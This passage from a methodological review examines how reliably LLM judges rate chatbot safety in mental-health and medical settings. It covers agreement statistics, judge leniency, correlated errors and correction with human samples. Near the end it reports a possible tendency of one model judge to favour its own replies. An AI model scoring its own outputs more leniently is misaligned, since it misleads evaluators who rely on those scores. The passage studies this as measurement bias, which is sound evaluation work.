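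A larger pool would also show how common each view is. One of the three psychiatrists insisted on an explicit reminder that the chatbot was an AI. If the three were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval for the share of all psychiatrists who agree would run from 1% to 91%, so the view could be rare or held by most of the profession. If ten of 30 psychiatrists agreed, the interval would be 17% to 53%, which is enough to show that the profession is divided.

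Jafari and colleagues chose the three psychiatrists for their different specialties and outlooks, not at random. This is a good way to find out which views exist, but it probably produces more disagreement than a random selection would. They describe their result as an existence proof and call for other panels to repeat the study.

A panel can agree much better when its questions are more specific. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, simulated 90 conversations between chatbots and users at different levels of suicide risk. Three clinicians from a team of six rated each conversation on five aspects of safety, using a form with 30 detailed items, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77, and all three clinicians gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases.

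All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, the company behind the test. They trained together and received feedback after every 30 conversations. The result is good evidence that clinicians can apply one set of rules consistently, but it doesn't show that other clinicians would accept those rules. Some disagreements were extreme. In about 63 of the 229 disagreements between pairs of clinicians, one chose "best practice" and the other "high potential for harm".

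### Comparing a judge with a majority

Bentley and colleagues gave the same form to a model judge, GPT-4o. Its ratings had an alpha of 0.81 with the clinicians' majority, higher than the 0.77 among the clinicians. A majority is easier to match than a single clinician because voting removes some individual mistakes, so the higher alpha doesn't show that the judge was more reliable than a clinician.

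A simple model shows how much easier it is. Pairs of clinicians gave the same rating in 83% of comparisons. Suppose each rating is either right or wrong, every clinician is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. Two clinicians then agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Setting this to 0.83 gives a q of about 0.906. A majority of three such clinicians is right 97.5% of the time, so a fourth clinician would match it with probability

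0.906 × 0.975 + 0.094 × 0.025 = 0.886.

The fourth clinician would therefore agree with individual colleagues 83% of the time and with their majority 89% of the time. The judge matched the majority in about 87% of comparisons, excluding those where either side chose "not relevant". The estimates for the fourth clinician are only approximate because the ratings had four categories, but the judge did no better than we would expect of another clinician.

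Comparing the judge with individual clinicians avoids the problem. The judge disagreed with a clinician in 232 of 1,350 comparisons, and the clinicians disagreed with one another in 229 of 1,350. By this measure, the judge was about as good a substitute for one clinician as another clinician. The judge was less dependable on the most dangerous behaviour. When most clinicians rated the potential for harm as high, the four models that Bentley and colleagues tried as judges gave the same rating only 77% to 85% of the time.

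*EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tests chatbots for undesirable behaviour, includes a similar comparison on 90 replies. The judge agreed with individual raters 86.7% of the time, and pairs of raters agreed with each other 88.9% of the time.

In *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy*, Beikzadeh, Asadollah salmanpour and colleagues (2026) made the comparison fair in another way. They asked clinicians which of two chatbots gave the better reply, then compared each clinician with the majority of the other clinicians. On safety, clinicians matched that majority 80.0% of the time, while the model judge matched the majority of all the clinicians 71.6% of the time. On overall preference, the judge had the higher agreement rate, 70.3% to 65.5%, but it had chosen the same chatbot every time, so it matched the majority without telling good replies from bad ones.

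This sort of failure shows up in kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a test of mental-health chatbots, a judge agreed with two experts on 78% to 87% of items, but kappa was only 0.33 to 0.39. Figures like these are typical when one answer is much more common than the other. If a judge and an expert each call 85% of replies harmful, they will agree 74.5% of the time by chance, so an observed agreement of 84% gives a kappa of 0.37. Each comparison also left out items the expert had rated neutral, which were probably among the hardest.

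### When no single answer is right

All these comparisons become harder to interpret when people legitimately disagree, because disagreement limits how high any judge can score. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a formal test that needs only a modest set of human ratings. The test leaves out each rater in turn and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining raters about as well as the omitted rater did. It requires a crossed design, but many datasets don't have one.

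Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, removed that requirement. Their procedure works as follows.

1. Draw a random sample of the items, with replacement.
2. Draw a few human ratings of each item, usually three, and calculate Krippendorff's alpha.
3. Replace one of the human ratings of each item with the judge's rating, and calculate alpha again.
4. Repeat many times. The judge passes if the data give good evidence that replacing a person lowers alpha by no more than a set margin.

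About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues tried 18 models on 20 datasets. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt, and in 95 with the best of several prompts for each model. The second figure probably includes some luck, because the best of several attempts tends to look better than it is. With either prompting method, the result depended mainly on the task, so a judge that has passed on one kind of material needs a new test on another.

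The test's margin is wider for contested material. By default, it allows disagreement, measured as one minus alpha, to rise by up to 10% when a model judge replaces a person. If human raters have an alpha of 0.80, the judge may lower it to 0.78. If they have an alpha of 0.24, as in DICES, the judge may lower it to about 0.16, a loss of almost a third. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. DICES is just above that threshold, and the three psychiatrists' overall alpha of 0.15 is below it.

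Passing the test shows that a judge can replace one person on a panel, not that it can replace the whole panel or that three judges are as good as three people. A judge can also pass while consistently contradicting a minority, because the test measures only what raters have in common, so Omar and colleagues suggest running it separately within each group of raters whose views matter.

### Are judges too lenient or too strict?

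In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations. Four models replied to each shortened conversation, and four model judges decided whether each of the 200 replies handled the missing information appropriately, for example by asking a question instead of giving a confident answer. Two independent clinicians and Afrasyab, a physician, rated 50 of the replies without seeing the judges' verdicts.

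The four model judges were generally more lenient than the two clinicians. They approved between 66% and 84% of the 50 replies, while the clinicians approved 52% and 70%. All four judges were significantly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the other. Compared with the majority of the three physicians, GPT-5.5 wrongly approved 16 replies and wrongly rejected one. Grok 4.3 had the most balanced errors, wrongly approving ten replies and wrongly rejecting four.

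This is good evidence of leniency relative to one clinician, but weaker evidence about doctors in general, because the two clinicians agreed on only 74% of the replies. Some of the shortened messages were also poor tests, since Afrasyab judged that 14 of the 33 different messages behind the 50 replies could still be answered properly.

Model judges are sometimes stricter than people. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), a test of health assistants for patients, model judges scored clinical safety an average of 0.95 points lower than licensed clinicians did. *Rating the Raters* also found that nine models called social media comments hateful more readily than the median person. That study used a many-facet Rasch model with a scale fixed by human ratings, so it could compare each model's threshold directly with people's. Across a larger group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to flag comments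 less readily. Replacing an old judge with a newer, more capable one could therefore lower the reported rate of hate speech even if the comments stayed the same.

A judge's bias can also vary within a single test. All nine models applied the general label "hate speech" more readily than their other answers would predict, but they were usually less likely than expected to say that a comment dehumanized people or called for violence. All nine also flagged comments about Muslims more readily relative to their usual thresholds, while most flagged comments about gay people less readily. Adjusting every score by the same amount would not remove these differences.

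### Judges that make the same mistakes

The nine models in the hate speech study often agreed with one another even where their use of the scale made little sense. On the question about violence, their agreement (alpha) was 0.76, but the steps between the five answers were out of order, so a higher answer did not reliably mean a more violent comment. Models may learn from similar data and favour similar answers, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right.

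Afrasyab's results allow a rough estimate of how much the model judges' mistakes overlap. The stricter clinician rejected 24 of the 50 replies. Of those, GPT-5.5 approved 17, Claude Opus 4.8 approved 16, Gemini 3.5 Flash approved 12 and Grok 4.3 approved nine. If the judges had erred independently, all four would have approved about two of the same replies, but they all approved the same eight. The clinician may have been mistaken or unusually strict on some of these, but an evaluator using that clinician as the standard would still find that extra judges often repeat the same error.

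If every pair of judges has errors with a correlation of r, the average of M judges is only as precise as the average of

M / (1 + (M − 1)r)

independent judges. The published vote counts for those 24 replies imply an average correlation of about 0.59. Four judges are then worth about 1.4 independent ones, and no number of similar judges would be worth more than 1/0.59, or 1.7. With only 24 replies, these figures are very approximate.

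The formula covers only the random part of the error. If every judge is ten points too lenient on average, the panel's average will stay ten points too lenient however many judges are added. Afrasyab found that pooling did not clearly improve agreement with the clinicians. When a reply needed approval from at least two of the four judges, agreement with the stricter clinician had a kappa of 0.30, compared with 0.55 for Grok 4.3 alone. Requiring approval from all four gave 0.56, mainly because that rule is stricter. The intervals around these figures overlap widely, so the results don't establish which rule is best.

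Running one judge repeatedly adds even less. When Bentley and colleagues ran each of four judges five times on the same conversations, alpha between runs was 0.92 to 0.98. Alpha between different judges was 0.78, about the same as between clinicians. Repeated runs measure how consistent a judge is, but they can't reveal a mistake it makes every time.

### How much the choice of judge matters

Using several judges reduces the risk of choosing an unusually strict or lenient one. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) estimated that risk for AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons. Three model judges rated 141 replies from four chatbots, under several wordings of the judging instructions. Messing used generalizability theory to divide the uncertainty in the average safety score by source.

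| Source of uncertainty in the average score | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Judges' overall strictness | 43.8% |
| Differences between replies within a hazard category | 20.8% |
| Judges' differing views of particular replies | 16.7% |
| Judges' differing reactions to the wording of instructions | 12.4% |
| Everything else | 6.3% |

The judges account for about 73% of the variance. If that estimate is right, doubling the number of judges would reduce the standard error by about 20%, while doubling the number of replies would reduce it by about 10%. As with a small team of human raters, an interval that ignores the choice of judge keeps narrowing as the test grows, even though much of the uncertainty remains.

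These percentages describe the average over the whole set. For single ratings, random variation between repeated runs mattered much more. The percentages also rest on only three judges, although the judges' share stayed between 68% and 83% when any one of them was left out. AILuminate has since adopted an evaluator trained for the purpose, so the figures don't describe its current official scores. As Messing acknowledges, the analysis shows how much judges differ but not which of them is right. Determining who is right requires labels from outside the panel.

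### Correcting judge scores with a human sample

An evaluator can measure a judge's bias by having people rate a random sample of the items that the judge has already rated. The corrected rate is

judge's rate on all items + (human rate − judge's rate on the sample).

Survey statisticians call this a *difference estimator*. It works even with a badly biased judge, as long as the sample is random and the human ratings are the standard the evaluator cares about. Afrasyab's figures show its effect on the share of replies that respond appropriately.

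| Judge | Judge's rate on all replies | Corrected to the stricter clinician | Corrected to the more lenient clinician |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 84% | 52% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81% | 53% | 71% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 76% | 56% | 74% |
| Grok 4.3 | 72% | 58% | 76% |

The model judges' rates differ by 12 points before correction and 6 points after. Switching from one clinician to the other moves every corrected rate by 18 points, so the choice of clinician matters more than the choice of judge. Collecting more model judgments cannot settle which clinician to follow.

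The correction removes bias but doesn't necessarily add much precision. With the stricter clinician's 50 ratings alone, the standard error of the rate is about 7.1 points. Adding Grok 4.3's ratings of all the replies reduces it to about 6.5, and adding GPT-5.5's ratings leaves it at about 7.1, because that judge disagreed with the clinician so often. (These figures treat the 50 replies as independent, though some answered the same message.)

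An evaluator can do somewhat better by giving less weight to a judge that predicts human ratings poorly. Let ρ be the correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings. With the best weighting and unlimited judge scores, the variance of the estimate is 1 − ρ² times the variance from the human ratings alone. A correlation of 0.6 therefore reduces the number of human ratings needed by 36%, and a correlation of 0.9 by 81%.

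Model judges save the most human work where people already agree, because disagreement between people limits how high that correlation can go. Single ratings in DICES correlate only about 0.5 with average opinion, so even a judge that predicted the exact share of people who object to each conversation could replace at most a quarter of the human ratings needed to estimate an average harm rate. With clinicians who agree as well as those in Bentley and colleagues' study, a perfect judge could replace roughly three quarters.

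A correction estimated for an average also doesn't work for comparing models. GPT-5.5 approved 86% of its own replies, while the other three judges approved an average of 70% of them. Allowing for GPT-5.5's general leniency reduces the gap from 16 points to 11, and the remaining preference for its own replies is statistically uncertain. If that preference is real, subtracting the same amount from every model's score would leave GPT-5.5 with an unfair advantage. The evaluator would need a separate human sample for each model, and Afrasyab's 50 ratings provide only about 12 per model.
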